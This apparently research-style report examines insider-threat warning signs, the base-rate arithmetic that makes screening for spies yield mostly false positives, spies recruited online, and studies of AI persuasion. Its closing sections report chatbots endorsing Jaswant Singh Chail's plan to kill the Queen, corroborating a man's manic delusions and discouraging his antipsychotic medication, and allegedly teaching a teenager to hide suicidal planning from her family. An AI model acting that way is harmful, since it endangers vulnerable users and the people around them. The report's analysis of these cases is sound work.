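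Choosing a job for its access to secrets is more closely related to spying, and Montes and Myers both did it. But an employer sees only the application. Montes wrote that she wanted work related to her career interests, which was a good reason for a graduate in Latin American studies to apply. A job move is more suspicious if it brings more access without helping the person's career, though it may still have an innocent explanation.

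Looking at information not needed for one's job is the most useful of the three, because a manager can check for it without judging anyone's beliefs. Such a check might have exposed Myers, and possibly Kadish. Jaros and colleagues found that ten of the 83 people had viewed or downloaded protected information from a secure system beyond what their jobs required.

A disciplined spy can avoid this sign too. Montes stayed within her own subject and took nothing home. Of the 45 people whose methods Jaros and colleagues could establish, ten carried nothing out and relied on deliberately memorizing information, which bag searches and printing records would not have detected.

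## How well the signs predict spying

The warning signs miss some disciplined spies, such as Ana Montes. They also flag many innocent people, which is usually the bigger problem when looking for spies in a large workforce. A sign that most spies show is useless if it is just as common among their colleagues. Even if it is much less common among colleagues, most people who show it will be innocent because spies are so rare.

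### A million employees and 20 spies

Suppose that one million people hold security clearances and 20 of them are spying. A security office has a test that catches 78% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. All of these numbers are assumptions. The 78% comes from the exfiltration study by Jaros and colleagues, although they did not present it as a test's accuracy, and the 5% is invented.

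The test catches about 16 of the 20 spies (0.78 × 20 = 15.6). It also flags about 50,000 innocent people (0.05 × 999,980 = 49,999), so about one flagged person in 3,200 is a spy. If a basic inquiry into each flagged person took one working day, the office would need about 200 investigators for a year.

The test provides some information, because a flagged person is about 16 times as likely to be a spy as someone picked at random. But the chance is still small, rising from one in 50,000 to about one in 3,100.

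The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people the test wrongly flags. In this table the test still catches 78% of spies:

| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 1 in 12,800 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 640 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 65 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 7 |

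For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could flag no more than about one in 64,000 innocent people. Catching more spies would barely help. If the test caught all 20 spies but still flagged 5% of innocent people, only one in every 2,500 people it flagged would be a spy.

Twenty active spies is a guess, but a reasonable one. In Herbig's database, 67 people began spying between 1990 and 2015, or two or three a year. If each spied for about five years, roughly 13 would have been active at any time, not counting those who were never caught. Even if there were 200 active spies, only about one flagged person in 320 would be a spy.

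### The same arithmetic for the polygraph

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gives a similar example in its 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. Ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and all 10,000 take a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they raise the threshold for failing so that only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the spies pass.

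The same kind of test can work well on people who are already under suspicion. The National Research Council considered a moderately accurate test that catches half of all liars. In a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive. In a workforce where one person in 1,000 is deceptive, someone who fails has a 0.4% chance. The council concluded that how common the offense is in the group (the base rate) matters far more than the test's accuracy or threshold. It applied this reasoning to any method of similar accuracy, so it should also hold for a list of warning signs.

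Besides taking up investigators' time, false positives may end loyal employees' careers and discourage good applicants. Agencies may also relax other precautions because they trust the test, even though Aldrich Ames and Montes both passed polygraphs while they were spying.

Two models with the same accuracy score can have very different false positive rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on invented company records, compares two models that both scored 0.80 on a common measure of accuracy. One had a false positive rate of 2.1% and flagged three people. The other had a rate of 81.3% and flagged 41. In a workforce of one million, those rates would produce about 21,000 and 813,000 false alarms.

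### Why 78% is not a detection rate

In the exfiltration study, 78% of people matched at least one of the ten behavioral threat assessment variables before their arrest. A manager could not have caught 78% of them with the same rule, because some of the variables, such as planning the theft, are parts of the crime itself.

The coders could also leave out demotions and divorces that seemed unrelated to the theft. A manager cannot know in advance whether a demotion will lead to a theft, so one using this sign would have to flag everyone who has been demoted.

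An innocent employee can also easily match at least one of the ten variables. If each variable applied to only 5% of innocent employees, and having one did not make another more likely, about 40% would match at least one. That would be 400,000 people in the imaginary workforce. Nobody knows the real figure because Jaros and colleagues did not study any innocent employees.

The 78% figure could also be too low, because public records leave out a lot. But fuller records on innocent colleagues would also show more warning signs.

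### Only the spies who were caught

Researchers can study only spies who have been caught, and the signs may have helped the authorities catch them. Suppose there are 100 spies, and half of them show visible signs. If the authorities catch 60% of the spies with signs and 20% of those without, they catch 30 with signs and 10 without. Researchers studying these 40 will find signs in 75% of them, although only 50% of all the spies showed signs.

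The size of this bias is hard to estimate. Russian sources, not warning signs, were decisive in identifying Ames and Robert Hanssen. The more often informants expose spies, the smaller the bias should be. But a spy who shows no signs and is never betrayed by an informant won't appear in any database.

### Coders who know the outcome

Hindsight can bias both the records and the people who code them. Jaros and colleagues used two independent coders, but this does not solve the problem, because both coders knew the person was guilty.

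One CIA officer had trouble with polygraph tests and spent extra money that came from a spouse's inheritance. The officer was not a spy, but if they had been, training courses would probably now present the spending and the polygraph trouble as obvious warnings.

Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing the files of spies with those of ordinary employees, removing anything that reveals the outcome, and asking coders to score them all. This would also provide a comparison group, which neither PERSEREC dataset has. The files would still differ in detail unless researchers used only records made before anyone suspected the spy.

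### Signs without clear limits

Loose definitions make the signs harder to test. Shaw and his colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long a stressor should count, or whether some, such as the death of a child, ever lose their effect.

Some predispositions are also common. Shaw and his colleagues cite an estimate that one American in ten has a personality disorder. If the same were true of the million cleared employees, about 100,000 of them would have one. Even if all 20 spies were among them, only one in 5,000 of that group would be a spy.

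### Tests of the pathway scores

Shaw and his colleagues have turned the critical pathway model into scoring tools. Shaw describes one, Pathfinder, that takes about two hours per case and compares a person's score with those of known offenders. A shorter index takes about 20 minutes, and its scores closely match Pathfinder's. Shaw also reports that different people scoring the same case with Pathfinder tend to agree. Such agreement is necessary for a useful score, but it doesn't show that the score predicts anything.

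The best evidence so far is a pilot study by Shaw and his colleagues that compared three groups. As expected, known offenders had the highest average score, at 51.7, followed by people referred for investigation at 27.0 and ordinary employees at 14.8.

Some of the gap probably comes from hindsight. The known offenders were archival cases, so investigators had already searched their lives for problems more thoroughly than anyone had searched the lives of the ordinary employees. The tools mostly add up the problems an analyst finds, so a fuller file tends to produce a higher score. The developers also built the model by studying known offenders, and the offense itself can involve behavior that counts toward the score.

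The middle group has a similar problem. Managers refer people for investigation because of things like rule violations and angry outbursts. The score counts these too, so a higher average for that group may only reflect how its members were selected.

Averages are also a poor guide to false positives, which depend on how widely the scores are spread. For example, suppose that the scores of both ordinary employees and offenders follow a bell curve, and that the threshold catches 78% of offenders. The test would wrongly flag about 60 ordinary employees in a million if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, were eight points in both groups, but about 60,000 in a million if it were 16. The developers have published neither the spread nor the number of people in each group, and they describe the results as preliminary.

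In a second pilot, researchers scored individuals repeatedly and found that the scores rose as the person came closer to the act. But a score that mostly adds up past problems tends to rise over time for anyone, so these scores need to be compared with those of troubled employees who never did any harm.

The developers acknowledge most of these gaps. They say the model still needs full validation, and they want to compare known offenders with ordinary employees and with people whom investigators suspected but cleared. They also accept that the model may miss people who, like Montes, give few signs. Their company sells training in the model, which is another reason to test it independently.

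### Recent studies with comparison groups

*Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* (Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell, 2026) avoids much of the hindsight problem by using assessments made years before the outcome was known. The researchers studied people who had volunteered for Swedish military training between 2010 and 2017. Of these, 650 later underwent a security investigation whose findings required a formal decision about their access. The researchers compared them with two control groups of 650 people, one matched by type of service.

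The earlier assessments, which included a test of cognitive ability and interviewers' ratings of psychological functioning and suitability for command, hardly distinguished the people investigated from the matched controls. On a three-point scale of psychological functioning, the people investigated averaged 2.21 and the controls 2.27. Age and sex were more useful. Men made up 95% of those investigated and about 85% of the controls. Even with all the variables combined, the models had only modest explanatory power, about 0.06 to 0.16 on a measure where zero means none.

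The study is good evidence against relying on broad psychological assessments, but it did not test whether they predict spying. In most cases, investigators had found criminal behavior, most often involving drugs or violence. Everyone in the study had passed a basic security screening, which may have removed some of the people with the worst problems. To protect people's identities, the armed forces had reduced the nine-point scales to three points, which could hide small differences. The study also did not test stressors or most behavior at work.

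Forsyth, Ewens and Anglim (2026), in *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, asked 470 people, mostly Australians, how likely they would be to commit espionage, fraud or computer sabotage in imagined situations. People who scored higher on manipulativeness, narcissism, callousness and sadism were more willing overall, with a correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation for espionage alone was only 0.31, so these traits accounted for about 10% of the differences in willingness to spy.

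Imagining a grievance or the loss of their job made people more willing to commit fraud and sabotage but not espionage. On a five-point scale, average willingness to spy was 1.89 at the start, 1.70 with a grievance and 1.64 when facing dismissal. This is another reason not to assume that findings about saboteurs apply to spies. But it is weak evidence that grievances do not lead to spying, because people are poor judges of what they would do in a crisis they have only imagined. Also, 71% of the participants were women, while nearly all the people in the exfiltration study were men.

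PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* summarizes a 2018 analysis that combined personal factors, such as marital status, with local ones, such as the property crime rate where a person lived. The researchers concluded that the method was workable, but they were predicting problems that might come before a serious incident, not espionage itself.

### The 2019 evaluation of psychological screening

The Defense Department asked PERSEREC whether it should give psychological tests to most or all applicants to prevent attacks by insiders. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts for *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (2019). They concluded that predispositions are clearly relevant to insider risk but that screening everyone would be premature.

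Traits such as introversion and narcissism are common, so treating them as warning signs would produce false positives, and nobody knows at what level they become a security concern. Most of the evidence came from case studies, which cannot show how strongly a trait is related to betrayal. In the preface, PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, calls the critical pathway "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model".

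Applicants also have good reason to lie. According to research that Baweja and colleagues cite, 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better. Someone who already plans to steal secrets has even more reason to lie. The researchers recommended questionnaires with built-in checks for dishonest answers.

An interview scored by a clinician relies less on applicants' own answers, but the one designed for security purposes takes 3 to 3.5 hours per person. PERSEREC counted 437,162 people going through clearance decisions in a study of 2022 data. Interviewing all of them would take roughly 650 to 770 clinicians working full time for a year.

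In 2015 PERSEREC found that the mental health question on the security clearance form led to follow-up inquiries about many people whose conditions did not pose an unacceptable risk, and that it probably missed others who were a risk. In 2017 the government narrowed the question to conditions and treatment more closely related to security.

All nine experts wanted the department to screen more people, but not everyone. Baweja and colleagues recommended starting with the highest-risk jobs, using the results to choose a smaller group for fuller evaluation, and reassessing employees if a coworker or supervisor raised a concern.

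Screening only the people in the most sensitive jobs is more sensible than screening everyone, but it reduces the false positive problem without solving it. If five of the 20 spies are among the 20,000 people with the most sensitive jobs, the test from the earlier example would catch about four of them and flag 1,000 innocent people. About one flagged person in 260 would be a spy.

### Using the signs to order inquiries and offer help

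People who work with the signs can reply that this arithmetic applies to a use they do not recommend. Shaw calls the critical pathway a "useful heuristic" for analysts and managers and says he never intended it as the definitive way to assess risk. He and his colleagues tell analysts to combine it with all the other available evidence. Used this way, the signs help a security office decide which inquiries to make first and which employees need support. The approach remains popular, and Fordham University's *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk Conference*, scheduled for November 2026, offered optional certification training.

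This reply is sound when there is already reason to suspect that someone in a small group is a spy. Suppose travel and access records narrow a search to 100 people, one of whom is a spy. A person flagged by the same hypothetical test would have about a one in seven chance of being that spy, high enough to justify a closer look.

Real searches may flag a larger share of innocent people. During the search that led to Ames, the CIA's investigator reviewed 90 employees and listed ten as suspects. If at most one of the 90 was a spy, his list included at least 10% of the innocent employees, twice the rate in the example.

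Combining several signs helps only if each provides separate information. Earl Pitts's move, money problems and resentment all came from one transfer, so they did not. A bank deposit made on the day of a secret meeting is much better corroboration, because a transfer would not explain it.

Giving someone less scrutiny because of good conduct is also risky. MITRE's *Accounting for Protective Factors in Screening, Vetting, and Insider Threat Decision-Making* proposes using favorable information to help decide which cases need attention. This could spare many innocent people an inquiry, but it could also have protected Montes, who had excellent evaluations and an award.

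The case for offering help is stronger, as long as agencies keep the help separate from decisions about clearances. If people can lose their jobs for accepting counseling, a false positive can harm someone who would never have spied.

The National Research Council advises that a positive polygraph result should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. This is a good rule for the warning signs too. But the council also notes that doctors who screen for disease can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. Security offices have no such test for disloyalty, so an investigation can end without clearing the person.

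Agencies could test whether the signs help them decide which reports to investigate first. They could score reports as they arrive, hide the scores from investigators, and later check whether cases with higher scores more often turned out to be serious. To evaluate a change in screening, Baweja and colleagues suggest measuring ordinary workplace misconduct, which is much more common than espionage, before and after the change. They add that organizations very rarely do this kind of research and rarely publish it when they do.

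## Insiders recruited online by human handlers

Recruits, who may have no grievance until a recruiter encourages one, are a minority in the databases. Herbig counts 67 people who began spying since 1990, of whom 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services brought in 60% of the recruits, or only about 16 people, and family or friends brought in the rest. Volunteers also outnumber recruits by about two to one in the exfiltration study by Jaros and colleagues.

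Neither set of figures shows how many recruits first met their recruiter online, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. John Demers, who headed the Justice Department's National Security Division, told NPR that Chinese intelligence officers often make first contact through LinkedIn or other social media because the FBI could catch them if they worked inside the United States.

The four people below are the closest human precedent for insiders recruited by an AI system, because at first they knew their recruiters only through messages or calls. Recruiters approached all four before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people presumably wrote the messages.

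### Kevin Mallory

Mallory was a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency officer who spoke Mandarin and ran a struggling consulting business in Virginia. According to court records, he had gone years without a steady job (Dilanian, 2019, *How a $230,000 debt and a LinkedIn message led an ex-CIA officer*). By January 2017 he was $12,205 behind on his mortgage. Most of his debt was a home equity loan.

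In February 2017 a supposed headhunter calling himself Richard Yang wrote to him on LinkedIn. The two had five connections in common, according to Giglio's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive*, and this may have made the message look routine. After some phone interviews, the headhunter passed him to Michael Yang, who claimed to work for a think tank in Shanghai.

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017), the FBI's sworn account of the case, Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April. He said he wrote two short, unclassified papers on US policy and received $10,000 on the first trip and $15,000 on the second, as a daily fee plus expenses. His contacts encouraged him to look for a government job and gave him a phone for secret messages. In early May, about three months after the LinkedIn message, he used the phone to send documents classified Secret and Top Secret. He told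 Michael Yang that "my object is to be paid".

Mallory is the only one of the four with a well-documented crisis before the approach. But no security office was responsible for watching him, because his clearance had ended in 2012. Dilanian reports that he lost it for improperly disclosing classified information, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* links the loss only to his leaving government service.

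He contacted former CIA colleagues, who grew suspicious and told the agency. In April customs officers searched him at the Chicago airport and found $16,500 in undeclared cash. He then arranged a meeting with a US agency and reported that his contacts in Shanghai were probably spies, but he did not admit to sending them secrets. When he showed the phone to FBI agents, messages he thought it had deleted appeared on the screen. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

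### Korbein Schultz

Schultz was an Army sergeant and intelligence analyst. Soon after he received a clearance for Top Secret and compartmented information, a client contacted him through a website for freelance work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The client claimed to represent a geopolitical consulting firm and to live in Hong Kong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gives dates for each step, which makes this the clearest public example of how a recruiter's requests can grow:

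| Date in 2022 | Request, offer or act |
|---|---|
| June 25 | The client asks what the war in Ukraine teaches about defending Taiwan |
| July 6 | Schultz submits a draft and receives $200 |
| July 8 | Schultz proposes a long-term partnership |
| July 12 | The client asks for documents that are not public, and says public material will earn less |
| July 27 | The client offers more for classified information and discusses untraceable communication |
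| August 4 | Schultz sends photographs of a restricted document about a military helicopter |
| September 27 | The client suggests finding a "third partner" |

Schultz went from the $200 paper to the helicopter document in less than a month. Each request was only slightly more serious than the last, and he often went beyond them. He sent at least 92 documents in all and received about $42,000 in 14 payments. The documents were restricted but unclassified, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*, although he had agreed to look for classified ones.

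The client also appealed to Schultz's imagination. Schultz wrote that he wished he could be Jason Bourne, the fictional spy, and talked about moving to Hong Kong. The client later offered to meet him at a Formula 1 race and make him a "senior partner" with a large signing bonus.

The 25-page indictment contains almost nothing about his private life. Its only hint of money trouble is a remark that he needed to get his "other BMW back", which could refer to a debt or just to a car he missed. Prosecutors mentioned no grievance against the Army.

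At least one colleague knew something about what Schultz was doing. He tried to recruit a friend, another Army intelligence analyst, who sent him a paper that the client dismissed as "too simple". Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment how much the friend understood, or how investigators discovered Schultz. Government computers recorded his downloads, which came in batches of up to 28 documents and included material on intercontinental ballistic missiles. An analyst in an infantry battalion would rarely need that material, but it is not suspicious in itself for an analyst to download military documents.

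In August 2023 Schultz and the client discussed the arrests of two Navy sailors accused of spying for China. The client told him to be more careful, and Schultz accepted another payment in October. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison.

Li Tian, an Army captain, allegedly started in a similar way, except that he contacted the other person first. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), he emailed a person in China in November 2021, mentioned a mutual friend and asked about work. He received $1,500 for documents about real estate, and the person then asked for material that was less public. If the allegations are true, he was looking for a job when he wrote, so he is hard to classify as either a volunteer or a recruit.

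### Jinchao Wei

Wei was a young sailor on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. On February 14, 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying* reports that eight days later Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man was "extremely suspicious." Wei said the man had offered him $500 to walk along the pier each day and note which ships were in port. He added that he was "no idiot" and that this was obviously espionage.

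A friend suggested that Wei delete the contact. The next day, Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app he thought was safer, and began to spy.

He started with photographs and ship locations and went on to sell about 60 technical manuals. The officer, whom he called "Big Brother Andy", sent him a new phone and computer and offered to pay for him and his mother to visit China. The judge put his total earnings at $12,816.59, according to KPBS's *San Diego sailor sentenced after spying for China* (2026). That is about $700 a month over 18 months, too little for shipmates to notice much change in how he lived.

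Nobody has described a crisis or grievance in Wei's life just before he was approached. His lawyers told the court that he grew up without his father and lived in a boarding home as a child after his mother took a job in Africa. In a letter to the judge, Wei mentioned "introversion and loneliness" and wrote that he had considered the officer a friend, TribLive reports. His lawyer said that he wanted to fit in and earn money, and that there was no evidence that he was loyal to China, according to Courthouse News' *US Navy sailor sentenced for spying for China*.

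Loneliness could explain why he kept talking to a stranger he distrusted. But he and his lawyers had good reason to stress it when asking for a lighter sentence, and many young sailors are lonely.

Public accounts of the sentencing do not explain how investigators found him. His lawyers said the government watched him for a year before his arrest in August 2023, so it had probably learned of the spying within about six months of its start. The same Chinese officer was paying another sailor, Wenheng Zhao, for similar information.

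### David Slater

Slater, a retired Army officer, was a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with passing classified information about the war in Ukraine, which he had learned in briefings, to someone he knew from a foreign dating site. This person claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine and, between February and April 2022, mixed affectionate messages with questions about what he had heard at work. Slater pleaded guilty in 2025.

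She offered him affection instead of money, so he had no payments to hide, and he didn't need to download or print anything. A security office could have learned of the relationship if he had reported it or someone had seen the messages, but little else would have given him away.

### Signs from the target, the contact and the theft

The table sorts the signs in the three cases that involved documents. Most of them appeared only after the recruiter had made contact.

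| Source of the sign | Mallory | Schultz | Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own life | Heavy debt; no steady job | Remark about a BMW | Loneliness, by his own account |
| The contact | Trips to Shanghai; undeclared cash; second phone; approaches to former colleagues | Payments; encrypted messages; attempt to recruit a friend | Payments; new phone and computer; messages to a friend about the approach |
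| Taking material | Scanning classified documents at a FedEx store | Large downloads; photographs of a screen | Manuals from restricted systems; photographs of the ship |

The first row may be short because court records are a poor source on private troubles. Prosecutors have to prove what a defendant did and knew, so they have little need to describe his marriage or mood. Schultz and Slater pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to bring out more. Dilanian points out that the public record on Mallory is unusually full because his case went to trial, which spying cases rarely do. Mallory also had the clearest crisis of the four, so fuller records might reveal similar troubles in the other three.

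However, recruits may start spying after less of a crisis than volunteers do. Schultz and Wei only had to answer a message and complete an easy first task, without having to find a buyer or risk walking into an embassy. Online contact also takes little effort, so a recruiter can write to many people and continue with those who reply, without first finding out who is in debt or unhappy.

Unreported foreign contact is the warning sign that best fits all four cases. It is also common in the exfiltration study, where 42 of the 83 people (51%) failed to report a foreign association as the rules required. But that count includes contact with handlers, which hardly any spy would report. A security office also has to learn of an unreported contact indirectly, such as from a payment, a trip or a friend who speaks up.

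### Warnings about online recruiters

After Schultz's guilty plea, the head of Army counterintelligence, Brigadier General Rhett Cox, told soldiers to report any request for classified or sensitive information within 24 hours or "be held fully accountable for their inaction". This advice is sensible for someone who has just received a strange message, but it is less likely to work on someone who has already accepted money. Schultz signed a memorandum acknowledging the 24-hour rule in about February 2023. By then he had been selling documents for more than six months, so reporting the client would have meant confessing.

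Training people to recognize a recruitment approach would not have been enough in these cases either. Wei had recently received Navy training on foreign recruitment, and he also read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of espionage. Schultz suspected that his client had ties to the Chinese government, and part of his job was to train other soldiers to protect sensitive information. Mallory told the FBI that his experience made it easy to spot an intelligence service's methods. All three went ahead anyway. The false identities may have mattered mainly because they made the first few messages feel harmless.

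Warnings may still work on many other people, who never appear in court because they ignored or reported the message. Stephen Preston, a retired Army counterintelligence officer, published an account of how a man named Yeo approached him in late 2018. Yeo worked for Chinese intelligence and looked for sources on LinkedIn. Preston found him eccentric and stilted, according to ClearanceJobs (2020). A stilted manner is a less dependable clue now that recruiters can use a language model to polish every message.

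Warnings could also be aimed at the target's friends. Wei's friend recognized something was wrong and gave reasonable advice, but nothing public indicates that he reported the approach. Most employees in MITRE's fake-recruiter test didn't report the approach either. If Wei's friend had gone to Navy investigators that day, they might have reached Wei before he sent the officer anything important.

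## Evidence that AI conversation changes beliefs and conduct

The people who recruited Korbein Schultz, Jinchao Wei and David Slater mainly used written messages, and AI systems now write at least as persuasively as most people. No public case shows an AI system persuading an insider to spy or leak. The closest evidence comes from experiments on opinions and small acts, such as signing a petition, and from cases in which a chatbot went along with a dangerous plan or a false belief.

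### Changing opinions in one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by about 12 points compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

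The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points more |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points more |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 points more |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points more |
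| Information about the person | 0.4 points more |

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

An earlier experiment suggested that personal information matters much more. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they agreed with it more afterward were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. For example, if half of the opponents would have agreed more with a human debater, about 65% would have agreed more with GPT-4. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

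The 2025 experiments were much larger, so their finding that personal information had a small effect is probably more reliable. But neither team tested a system that had spent months learning what a person resents or fears.

AI systems can also change strongly held beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Across nine trials of this kind, belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

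Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. This advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems provided, since it disappeared when the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

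Among people who returned five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

Espionage is an act, so experiments that measure behavior are more relevant than those that measure opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, about seven minutes with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

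The models and instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Giving facts about the issue was effective at changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

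This suggests that getting a sympathetic person to act may be easier for an AI system than turning a loyal one. Human recruiters have also relied on existing sympathies, as Cuba did with Ana Montes, who already opposed US policy.

However, the acts in these experiments were legal and easy. The one task that took some effort was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's sponsor. Talking to a model added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out the petition on child poverty.

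Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the debate study, also tested whether conversation changes donations. After talking with an AI system or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When people made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect either effect.

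### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A recruiter usually has weeks or months to persuade someone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of contact that long, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and had US voters use it for four weeks, then assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version quietly argued against the person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

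Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of the other participants had a single open argument with a chatbot, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been a ballot proposal, these shifts would have changed about 1% and 21% of votes, respectively.

The hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But those who did see the arguments hardly changed their views either, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People also rated the biased chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

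These results are good evidence that a company could not easily change its users' politics in secret. They are less reassuring about someone who complains to a chatbot about his employer every night, because he raises the subject himself, so the chatbot doesn't have to. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

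### Jaswant Singh Chail

The best-documented case of a chatbot going along with a violent plan is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. The judge's sentencing remarks, *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), give a detailed account based partly on the evidence of three psychiatrists.

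On December 2, Chail joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions. He named his companion Sarai. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages, which is more than 200 a day. He told Sarai on December 5 that he was an assassin and on December 17 that his purpose was to kill the Queen. When he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

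He had formed the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before he joined the app, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. He was also already depressed and isolated. He had suffered sexual abuse as a child, his twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and his attempts to join the armed forces had failed. The judge found that he had become psychotic by December, but that he had formed the plan before the psychosis began.

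The chatbot may still have made the attempt more likely. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another, who did not think he was psychotic, agreed that its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions.

The chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. It had told him that his purpose was to live, and he told police that he gave himself up because he remembered this. His account could be self-serving, but the judge accepted that he had abandoned the plan for this reason.

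Chail's family noticed he lacked energy, but he was working, living at home and not causing much concern. He had the crossbow sent to a workplace and told relatives he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. He sent a video announcing his plan to his sister and about 30 other people only minutes before he surrendered.

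### False beliefs that chatbots reinforced

Most of the other well-documented cases involve delusions. For *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had access to the patient's conversation with the chatbot. He was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, but he had gambling debts and stress at work, and one of his parents had died a few years earlier. After taking several drugs at an event, he barely slept for a week and came to believe that his brain had been perfected.

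ChatGPT told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." It gave some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic medication doctors had prescribed. He refused it in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. His partner and a friend had noticed the change within a week and taken him to the hospital. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode.

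Adam Hourican, a 52-year-old former civil servant in Northern Ireland, turned to the chatbot Grok for comfort after his cat died, according to Techedt's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns*. Within weeks he was waiting at 3 a.m. with a hammer and a knife for attackers he believed the chatbot's maker had sent. The account is brief and secondhand, so he may have had other troubles that it leaves out.

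Relatives can also miss the conversations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to the hospital after a week of insomnia and strange behavior. They discovered thousands of chatbot messages spanning three months only when they took away her phone. She also had a fever and other physical symptoms, so the chatbot may not have been the main cause.

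A lawsuit filed in November 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini taught another 13-year-old to hide her distress from her family while she planned her suicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint states that she had no history of mental illness and that the school's monitoring software, not her family, raised the alarm. No court has ruled on these claims.

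### How many of these people were already ill

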